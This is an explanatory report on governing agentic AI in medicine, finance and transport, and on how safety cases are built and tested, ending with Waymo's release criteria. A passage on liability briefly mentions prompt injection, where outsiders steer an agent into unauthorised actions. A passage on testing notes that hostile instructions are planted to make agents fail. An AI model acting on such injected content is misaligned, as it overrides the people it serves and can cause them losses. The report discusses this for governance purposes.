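# Agentic AI in Regulated and Safety-Critical Settings: Governance Problems, Cases and Safety Cases

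## What changes when a machine makes a regulated decision

An agentic AI system pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through software tools or machinery. Companies and public bodies are introducing these systems, alongside older kinds of automation, in medicine, aviation, road transport, finance and public administration, where the law requires a licence, a certificate or a named responsible person. Lawmakers wrote the rules in these fields for tools and the professionals who use them. Most of the governance problem arises because a system that acts by itself does not fit well into either category.

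### One prescription, decided three ways

When a patient's blood-pressure tablets are running out, a doctor ordinarily renews the prescription. The doctor's licence gives the authority to do this, and the same doctor must look at recent readings and blood tests, check what else the patient takes, call the patient in if something looks wrong, sign the record, and answer to a licensing board if the decision was careless.

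If the doctor uses software that reads the record and recommends renewal, formal responsibility stays the same. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* places clinical accountability with the licensed professional who approves the decision, and responsibility for the documentation with whoever signs it. But the decision now also depends on the developer's judgement, and the developer may not have to prove to any regulator that the advice is sound. Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that in the United States the 21st Century Cures Act excludes certain decision-support tools from device regulation. The duty to vet such a tool then falls on the doctor, who is seldom equipped to do it.

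Finally, let an agent renew the prescription alone. Several duties now have no obvious holder.

| Duty | Doctor | Doctor with software advice | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the authority to prescribe | Doctor | Doctor | Nobody, unless a statute or waiver grants it |
| Weigh the patient's readings and other drugs | Doctor | Doctor in law, software partly in practice | No licensed person |
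| Spot the unusual case and refer it | Doctor | Doctor | A rule that the developer wrote |
| Sign the record | Doctor | Doctor | No individual |
| Answer to a disciplinary board | Doctor | Doctor | Nobody the board can discipline |
| Compensate for harm | Doctor, insurer or employer | The same, perhaps with the developer | Unsettled between developer and clinic |

Even the question of which rules apply is unsettled. Utah lets an AI system renew some prescriptions under a state waiver and treats this as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But Penn LDI reads federal guidance as making the same system a medical device.

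### Agency and autonomy

The renewing agent is an autonomous decision system, meaning any system, agentic or not, whose output takes effect without a human deciding the individual case. The category is old and includes programs that refuse benefit claims by fixed formula, which nobody would call agents. Usage of "agentic" also varies. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from a forum of four British regulators, uses the term only for several agents working together, and counts some systems without a language model as agents.

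Agency is what a system can and may do, while autonomy is how far it acts without a human deciding or approving. People confuse the two, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy, whereas an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user has a lot of agency and little autonomy. The paper also argues that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can keep a very capable agent's autonomy low by making it consult the user before every action.

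*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses this distinction to define a design space for regulated work. It adds five levels of agency to Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, which are each named for the human's role.

| Level | Autonomy: what the human does | Agency: what the system can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: commands each sub-task | Reasons over the material supplied, with no tools |
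| 2 | Collaborator: works back and forth with the system | Uses safe local tools, with no outside access |
| 3 | Consultant: confirms direction while the system leads | Reads outside sources but cannot change them |
| 4 | Approver: signs off consequential actions | Makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Observer: monitors and can step in | Makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final filings |

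Safin and Balta then argue that a designer must choose a system's autonomy and agency together. At low autonomy, a person sees the system's mistakes before they take effect. As autonomy rises, this becomes less likely, so the system will work reliably only if its tasks are limited to what the model can manage unaided. A system with more autonomy should therefore have narrower agency. Legal requirements for human oversight support the same tradeoff, because they increase with the consequences of an action.

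They give no formula, but a rough one captures the reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that a person catches in time, and *h* the harm from one that isn't caught. The expected harm per action is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *h*. If an agent errs once in 200 renewals and a reviewing doctor catches 60 per cent of the errors, two bad renewals in every thousand reach a patient, compared with five if no doctor reviews them. Bringing the expected harm back down without the doctor means lowering *p* by giving the agent easier cases, or lowering *h* by limiting the damage it can do in each.

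On this view, a powerful system that acts only when an official triggers each step (Safin and Balta call it a "supertool") is workable, and so is an unattended monitor that scans new legislation and posts briefings but cannot alter any record. The difficult systems combine high agency with high autonomy, such as an agent that files an entire procurement while a human only watches. The agent that renews prescriptions on its own belongs to this group or comes close to it.

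The coupling holds for a given model, and Safin and Balta accept that a task that needs sign-off under a weak model may run unattended under a stronger one. In one of their worked examples, experts at a public body approved each item of incoming mail before an agent forwarded it to the right unit. As the classifier improved, the designers dropped the approval step and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta report no error rates for this change, and they describe their curves of equally viable designs as qualitative sketches. The design space can therefore help a designer reason, but it can't be used to determine where the safe limit lies.

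The weaker point is *c*. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. Where that happens, *c* is already near zero at the approver level, and the organisation has granted wide agency based on a safeguard it doesn't have.

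The agency scale is also hard to apply outside office work, because its upper levels depend on how easily someone can undo a change to a record. In medicine or transport, the difficulty of undoing an action depends on its effects on bodies and vehicles, so an entry that looks reversible on screen may not be. For example, a pharmacy can cancel a renewal in its database after the patient has swallowed the tablet.

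### Licensing a person, approving a product, supervising a firm

Regulated fields control decisions in three main ways, often at once, and each carries its own picture of the decider.

Licensing is designed for human decision-makers. A medical licence covers a wide, loosely defined range of work because a trained person should know when to stop and refer. Licensing also relies on practitioners changing slowly and independently of one another. A doctor changes over a career, but the change takes decades and affects one practice. A developer, however, can replace a model overnight in every clinic that uses it, and every copy has the same faults.

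Some physicians and lawyers propose licensing AI. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, observe that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, whereas language models have broader uses. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out a licensing scheme in which "digital boards" could put a system on probation, require a patch or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable while the licence was restricted, and developers would take on liability as the system gained autonomy. The scheme usefully requires a system to earn independence in stages. But discipline cannot deter software, which has no career to lose, so any deterrence has to come from the developer's risk of losing money.

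Product approval assumes that a person makes the decision and uses the product as a tool. The regulator examines a fixed design for a stated purpose. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) describes the FDA's device rules as built for static products, whose classification depends on intended use. Kim (2026) calls it a critical error to force medical AI into this framework at all, partly because device review relies on equivalence, a theory that Kim finds incompatible with machine learning. That may be too strong, since McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 a company announced FDA clearance for an agentic clinical platform that uses patient-facing language models. But regulators can only approve a product for a stated purpose, and the purpose of an open-ended agent is difficult to state.

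Of the forms of regulation, supervision of a firm seems best suited to agents because it assumes the least about who makes decisions. The regulator deals with the organisation, even as its staff and systems change. In British finance, the Senior Managers Regime assigns each area of a firm's business to a named individual, who must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches there. But in *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech at the start of his review, Mills (2026) said that AI challenges three assumptions behind this approach: that systems updated occasionally, that models behaved predictably, and that responsibility sat clearly within the firm.

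In his finished review, Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well while the human is operator, collaborator or consultant, but gets harder to apply when the human only approves. It reaches a "pressure point" when the human only observes, because a manager will struggle to show meaningful control. The rules on operational resilience, which require firms to keep important services running, come under strain at a much lower level of autonomy, when AI is only a tool, because many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Keeping autonomy low does not remove this risk, since a bank whose staff approve every action still stops working if its model provider does.

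### Six questions for any machine that decides

All three forms were designed for decisions made by either a person or a fixed instrument, and an AI agent is neither. Together, the forms leave six issues to settle for each system.

Agentic AI makes it less clear who holds the authority to decide. With older automation, an organisation chose in advance which decision to hand over. A bank that scores loan applications by formula knows that it has delegated loan decisions. An agent with an open-ended task works out for itself which decisions the task involves. An agent told to keep a patient's blood pressure under control might renew a drug, change a dose or order a test, although nobody delegated those decisions individually. It is also not obvious who grants the autonomy. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* notes that the developer, the deployer or the end user may make that choice, with direct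 consequences for the people affected.

A system's operating scope is the set of conditions and tasks for which it has approval. Efforts to limit that scope can draw on a long tradition of graded automation, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation. It cites the levels of driving automation as a case where such a scale serves as a basis for regulation. Machines made for one job also had many of their limits built in, but a language model will take almost any request that can be put into words, so its limits have to come from outside the model. Safin and Balta recommend "tool fencing", in which the tool itself checks every call and rejects those outside permitted targets or values.

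Agents change what evidence is needed before release. Mills observes that rules-based and task-specific models often behaved predictably once in use. Testers could not try every input, but they knew what a right answer looked like. Agents add chains of actions. DRCF cites an Allianz system in which seven specialised agents process a single claim for spoiled food. If each of seven steps went right 99 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, about seven claims in a hundred would contain a mistake. In practice errors are not independent, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. A safety case, the structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, therefore has to cover the whole chain, because good scores for each component don't show that the whole chain is safe.

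Agents leave people less time to intervene because they speed up work that used to include pauses. DRCF gives the example of an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the new risks come primarily from "the ability for something to be done at pace", according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Automated trading and flight controls acted faster than people could react long before language models, and braking a car was never reversible. A human may approve each decision before it takes effect (prior review), check all or some decisions afterwards (retrospective review), or take over cases that the system hands over because it should not decide them (escalation). Designers can also restore a delay deliberately, as in Safin and Balta's "write staging",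 which holds an action as a draft until someone commits it. Escalation is a less certain remedy because it relies on the system to identify the cases it should not decide.

An approval can be out of date within a month after an update to the system it covers. Software has always needed patches, and even an unchanged model can perform worse as fraud patterns or customers change, which engineers call drift. The newer problem is that a supplier may change the system without any decision by the organisation that answers for the result. Mills asked in his speech what "reasonable steps" could mean when a model updates weekly and contains components that the firm doesn't control.

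Manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians were already arguing over who is responsible when ordinary devices cause harm. Agents add a model provider, a system builder and a deployer, a division of responsibility that DRCF calls the "many hands problem". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm writing about an American bill on consumer agents, describes how outsiders can also steer an agent through prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes their content for the user's instructions. The bill does not specify who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. According to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, European law does not adjust liability to a system's declared level of autonomy.

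### Whether existing law is enough

British regulators mostly think existing law is enough. The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on existing frameworks, which it says mitigate many of the risks. DRCF's four members agree that current regimes cover agents, and that organisations remain just as responsible for obeying the law when they use autonomous systems. In October 2026 they issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing frameworks apply to personal agents. The American law firm Mayer Brown similarly argues in *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that agents are a type of AI, so laws on AI or on particular subjects such as lending already cover them. Relying on existing law also has a practical advantage, because general duties still apply when the technology changes, while a statute drafted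 around this year's agents might not.

Critics answer that a duty can remain in force and still be impossible to perform. Davis Wright Tremaine says the rules on unauthorised transactions offer partial analogies but "do not map neatly onto autonomous conduct". In medicine, Kim wants to reform the device framework, while advocates of licensing want a new institution. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England is more cautious. She says regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral frameworks are still sufficient as AI becomes more capable, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

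The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they tend to have different duties in mind. When the law obliges an organisation to achieve a result, such as good outcomes for customers, the obligation is the same whether a clerk or an agent does the work. But if the law requires a particular human to examine, approve or sign something, an agent acting alone cannot meet that requirement without a change in the law or a waiver. Finance has more duties of the first kind and medicine more of the second, which partly explains why the FCA is less worried than the doctors.

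Even in finance, the general duties need more detail. Mills concludes that the framework "does not need to be replaced", but also that it was designed for decisions that people make and approve, and that some parts are structurally mismatched to highly autonomous systems. No firm that responded to his review wanted the accountability model changed, but firms asked for guidance on the reasonable steps expected of managers. In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, with expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents and has described good and poor practice.

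## How a safety case is built and tested

Guidance like the FCA's describes what a firm should achieve and leaves the firm to show that it has. Engineers in hazardous industries have met this kind of duty for decades by submitting a safety case to an assessor, who decides whether the argument is sound. The lack of a fixed checklist makes the method suitable for machines that rule-writers did not anticipate, but it also makes a bad safety case easy to write.

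### From Piper Alpha to a legal duty

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, but safety cases became famous because of a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. According to the official inquiry, as reported in Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates, night staff tried to restart a pump on 6 July 1988 without knowing that a safety valve was missing. The escaping gas set off a series of explosions, and 167 people died.

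Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them all. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), then head of the new offshore regulator, explains how the recommendations went beyond earlier law. Onshore chemical sites had sent the authorities safety reports since 1984, after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 workers and dioxin was released at Seveso in Italy, but these reports only had to give information. Under the new regime, an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or reject the demonstration. After November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case.

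Barrell saw the document mainly as a way for operators to learn about their own risks by preparing it, and less as an aid to inspectors. The work was supposed to make them look at how all the activities on an installation interact, such as restarting a pump while a valve is missing, instead of examining one item of hardware at a time.

Safety cases have since spread to railways, cars, defence and medicine. The FDA asks infusion pump makers for a safety case, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). England's health service expects clinical safety cases for health software.

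### The parts of the argument

Most safety arguments follow a model of reasoning that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in the 1950s. In this model, data support a claim, a warrant explains why the data are relevant to the claim, and a rebuttal describes the circumstances in which the claim would fail. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, stresses that these arguments are mostly inductive, so the evidence makes the top claim probable but does not prove it.

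Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common way to draw such an argument, uses a different shape for each part. A goal is a claim, a strategy is a way of dividing it into smaller claims, and a solution is a piece of evidence at the bottom of the diagram. Context defines the terms in a claim. An invented example is a driverless cart that carries linen around a hospital and whose only hazard is that it might strike someone.

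| Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The cart is acceptably safe for carrying linen on ward corridors | Top of the argument |
| Context C1 | The cart is model 3 with software 2.1, carries up to 80 kg and moves at up to 1 metre per second | G1 |
| Context C2 | Ward corridors are level, dry and lit | G1 |
| Context C3 | "Acceptably safe" means that every risk in the hazard log is as low as reasonably practicable | G1 |
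| Strategy S1 | Deal with each hazard in the log in turn | G1 |
| Goal G2 | The risk of striking a person is as low as reasonably practicable | S1 |
| Goal G3 | The scanner detects a person 3 metres ahead; solution: detection trials | G2 |
| Goal G4 | The cart stops within 1 metre of detecting someone; solution: brake measurements | G2 |
| Goal G5 | If the scanner misses someone, a bumper switch cuts the motor before the cart can injure them; solution: impact tests | G2 |
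| Goal G6 | No further precaution is reasonably practicable; solution: a costed list of rejected options | G2 |

A reviewer starts at G1 and checks at each step whether the lower claims, if true, would be enough to support the claim above. The context matters as much as the tests. If porters load the cart with 160 kg, the brake measurements no longer apply, and G1 loses its support even though every document in the file is still accurate.

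Strategy S1 depends on the hazard log, a running record of each identified hazard and what the developers have done about it. The argument is divided by logged hazard, so its lower levels will not reveal any hazard that the log omits. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the log begins with three hazards (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), and only a review of experience with earlier pumps identifies a fourth, an allergic reaction to the materials.

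The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test comes from British safety law. Barrell describes it as weighing a risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it. The operator may refuse a precaution only if the burden is out of proportion to the risk, and must prove that it is. The maker of the cart would have to fit a £40 foam bumper that reduced fractures to bruises, but would not have to build a separate corridor to prevent the bruises.

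ALARP sets no numerical limit on risk, and it becomes stricter as precautions get cheaper. Someone deciding whether to release an autonomous system therefore usually wants an acceptance criterion too, such as a maximum injury rate.

### Methods for machines that learn

The cart's scanner could be a simple laser that stops the motor when anything comes within range. If the maker replaces it with a camera and a neural network, G3 becomes much harder to support, because the network learns to recognise people from training data instead of following rules an engineer specified.

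Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage method for this problem, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Each stage produces evidence and provides a ready-made argument pattern to put it in.

In the first stage, scoping, developers take a safety requirement for the whole system and assign part of it to the learned component. In one of the guide's examples, a car's detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, and locate them correctly, from 50 metres away. The requirement can be less strict if another component or a person provides backup, although developers have to allow for people's tendency to trust the machine too much.

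In the second stage, developers translate the requirement into quantities they can measure on a model. The guide suggests placing the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and in all the lighting the car will encounter. A detector that met this standard could still be wrong seven times in a hundred, so the car's safety depends on how the rest of the system uses its output. A human driver can decide what is safe enough while driving, but Hawkins and colleagues observe that the developers of a learned component will probably have to set such thresholds at the design stage.

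The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The guide cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose reported accuracy was excellent, but 93.6 per cent of the records it learned from came from men. The developers then train the model and test it internally (stage four), verify it on data kept out of development (stage five), and test it again inside the finished system (stage six). If any stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the method to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and found that the process required 34 separate items of evidence.

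AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole system as given and mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same six stages and covers traditional machine learning, not large language models, for which other researchers have proposed separate safety arguments. York still offers the 2021 method.

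York's companion guide covers the whole machine and its surroundings. Version 1.1 appeared in July 2026, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE has eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios, including those that arise from the system's interaction with its environment.
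3. Settle a safe operating concept, meaning what the system must do, and within what limits, to stay safe in those scenarios.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets them.
6. Manage hazardous failures within the design.
7. Deal with operation at and beyond the edge of the approved context.
8. Verify the behaviour of the whole system.

For the linen cart, stage two might reveal that people step backwards out of lifts, and stage seven would cover what the cart does on a wet floor. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, also at York, note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) that SACE encourages testing in simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it.

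The American standard UL 4600 applies the safety case approach to vehicles that drive with no human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case built from explicit claims and supplied long lists of prompts for developers to consider. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and calls for design teams to add to the lists. It does not cover how alert human drivers are, so it is of limited help with a system that hands control back to a person in difficult moments. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) pairs it with a newer international standard, arguing that older automotive standards are insufficient for the higher levels of automation.

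### What a clean test record can prove

Developers often support a claim like G3 with a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. How much such a run proves is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

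(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound comes very close to 3/*n*.

After 250 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2 per cent. That is weak evidence for an agent that makes many decisions, since 100,000 decisions at that rate would include 1,200 failures. An agent that got one in every 200 prescription renewals wrong would still have a 29 per cent chance of completing 250 without an error. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails.

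RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known calculation of this kind in 2016. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

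Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent, the system does not change, and test conditions resemble real use. Software updates and open-ended tasks undermine all three assumptions.

An update that mislabels one drug can make every copy of a system fail in the same hour, and a record of scattered successes does not measure that risk. Within an open-ended task, an agent that misreads a patient's record at the second step may also get the next forty steps wrong. Each whole task therefore counts as one trial, and a log of 10,000 actions may contain only 200 trials.

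An update also produces a new system, so strictly speaking the count of trials goes back to zero. A supplier that updated its model every week would have to run 30,000 trials in seven days, more than 4,000 a day, for each version. The supplier can argue that a change does not affect safety, but the old trials cannot show this, so it needs evidence about the change itself. An agent that keeps notes or acquires new tools during a long task may also change between updates.

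Conditions of use can change while the software stays the same. The AMLAS guide by Hawkins and colleagues mentions models for predicting deaths among Covid patients in intensive care that were highly sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, which varied with the demand for beds. An update that adds a new ability attracts requests that no tester tried. Testers can't draw a representative sample of tasks for an open-ended agent, because nobody has a list of what people will ask it to do. People who plant hostile instructions for an agent choose them because they cause failures.

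Developers have two main ways to get more out of limited testing. One is to search for difficult cases. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and directs part of the effort at hazards nobody has thought of. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to invent scenarios for a simulated robot and a second to criticise them, and they report finding more edge cases than baseline methods did. Searching for difficult cases is a good way to find faults, but a test run without failures on deliberately hard cases cannot be used in the 3/*n* formula, because such cases are not a sample of ordinary use.

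The other way is to design the system so that each part needs less evidence. If the cart's scanner misses one person in 100, the bumper switch fails one time in 100, and the two fail independently, then both fail in one encounter in 10,000. About 300 failure-free trials of each part would support those figures, whereas the complete cart would need about 30,000. The same reasoning favours a run-time monitor, a simple, verified component that watches a complex one and takes over when a safety limit is near. The saving depends on independence, though, and would be lost if a power fault could disable both the scanner and the switch. The safety case therefore also needs an argument for independence, which depends more on the engineers' judgement than on counting trials.

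### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Critics say this judgement is biased. The best known is Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. According to Hawkins's summary, she objects that authors who set out to show a system is safe collect supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. They often start when the design is finished, too late to improve it, and treat the job as producing a document.

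The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with everyone on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident because they had created a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same review, which also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Both readings are fair to the text. They differ over whether organisations under commercial and time pressure will usually prepare safety cases carefully, and one crash is not enough evidence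 to decide that.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce. But Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who check compliance in civil aviation would not suffer from the same bias "in spades". His point weakens the case for going back to checklists, although it doesn't show that safety cases are free of the bias.

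The main constructive reply is to make the people writing a safety case look for reasons they might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls these reasons defeaters, and requires a systematic search for them and a record of how the writers answered each one. In the procedure that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes, the writers first build a positive case from evidence to the top claim, then a negative case of doubts and objections. They aim for a justification so thorough that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision.

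Hawkins builds a similar search into the drafting. After writing each new level of the argument, the developers list what could defeat it. Some challenges rebut a claim, as a collision during trials would rebut G2. Others undercut the link between the evidence and the claim. If everyone in the cart's detection trials wore a high-visibility jacket, G3 might still be true, but the trials would be poor evidence for it. The developers can then answer the challenge, change the design, supply evidence about how far to trust a document or test, or set up checks and monitoring for when the system is in use.

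This is better than asking a reviewer to find fault at the end, but it still depends on somebody thinking of the right objection. Hawkins's example includes the allergic reaction because people had used insulin pumps before, and the developers of a new kind of agent have no such history to consult. Hawkins therefore keeps an independent review as a later step.

Some researchers also want to attach a probability to the top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method would give practitioners trustworthy results, since the inventors mostly support their methods with a worked example that gives a plausible answer. Assurance 2.0 has its own method, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values it produces mean little and should be used only for comparison.

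### Evidence that safety cases reduce harm

The most direct evidence comes from the offshore industry. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, examined the first two years of the new regime in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). On thirteen installations whose safety cases contained enough data, expected deaths fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year before the planned improvements to 1.19 after them. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall. The regulator's questions had also led to physical changes, such as better fire protection for escape routes.

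However, these deaths were predictions, which the operators and their contractors had calculated for the same documents that were being evaluated. Other laws, commercial plans and the shock of Piper Alpha probably also contributed to the improvement, according to the evaluation. Of the 21 companies surveyed, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the others credited Cullen's report. Compliance cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, and managers complained widely of bureaucracy. Among the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent felt more confident that someone was managing the risks, but a culture of paper safety would also produce that confidence.

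A quarter of a century later, Habli and colleagues found little evidence that was more rigorous, and they call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and they describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Their verdict deserves weight because they teach and develop the method, and two of them helped to write AMLAS. They explain that better evidence is scarce because serious accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. Most other safety methods also lack such evidence, so it is more useful to compare safety cases with rivals such as detailed prescriptive standards.

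Habli and colleagues suggest that the effect of a more rigorous safety argument may depend on how novel the system is. They propose testing two hypotheses. The first is that a more rigorous argument might make very little difference to the software that controls a piloted airliner's wheel brakes, because engineers already understand the problem. The second is that it might reduce accidents and near misses in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A proper trial would track such events over five years of operation. They doubt that industry would fund one, and recommend starting with close observation of single projects, which is more practical.

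## Driverless taxis: Waymo's safety case and California's freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in taxis without human drivers. It has published its method for arguing that the cars are safe enough and has had outside auditors check how it manages that argument. It also reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. In November 2026, California nevertheless ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

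Waymo's driving system is agentic in the sense used here because it makes a long series of choices about speed and steering to reach a destination. But its engineers built it only to drive, so it is much narrower than a general-purpose language-model agent. They class it as Level 4 automation, which means it does all the driving, including getting itself to safety after a fault, but only within an approved operating scope.

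### What Waymo has to prove

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case. The top-level claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if society would find it unacceptable in the circumstances. The claim covers the whole taxi service, including the roadside crews and the staff who assist cars remotely, because failures elsewhere in the operation can hurt someone even when the car drives well.

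Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet, such as a stranger getting into a car or depot staff skipping a check. The remedy for a hazard can come from a different layer, as when a car with a blocked view slows down.

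Each layer needs its own acceptance criteria. For behaviour, Favarò and colleagues want the criteria to cover five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, whether the Waymo car started the conflict or responded to someone else's mistake, which ability is being tested (obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions), whether the system is working normally or degraded, and whether the criterion applies to single events or overall rates.

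A car that drives into a closed lane has started the conflict itself and broken a traffic rule, even though none of its equipment has failed. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests would not reveal this problem, because they put a car in working order into conflicts that other road users start. The five dimensions help reviewers see which kinds of failure no test has covered.

The choice between judging cars by single events and by overall rates mattered most on the freeways. Favarò and colleagues warn that aggregate measures alone may miss how a car performs in a single scenario. They want criteria for both single events and overall rates, so that a car with a good crash rate can still fail if it behaves dangerously in one recurring situation.

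Waymo then examines the finished argument in what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment. Working from the top down, reviewers ask whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the main claim. Working from the bottom up, they ask whether each piece of evidence is rigorous and covers enough situations. They also check that staff follow the procedures that the case describes. To limit confirmation bias, the people who write the safety case do not run the tests, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo.

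The 2023 paper is by its own description "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it does not contain the safety case. Outsiders can use it to judge whether Waymo asks sensible questions about its cars, but not whether the answers are good.

### Twelve criteria and a Safety Board

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lists the twelve criteria Waymo applies before it releases a new version of the system.

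| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and dealt with every cause above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable check for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car compares with a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
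| Predicted collision risk | Forecast crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slow driving, including near fast roads |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and event rates for obeying traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of, and performance in, scenarios that could cause serious injury |
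| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve on time every risk that stays above "very low" |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet in use, with the option of suspending service |

Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes them harder to change after a disappointing result.

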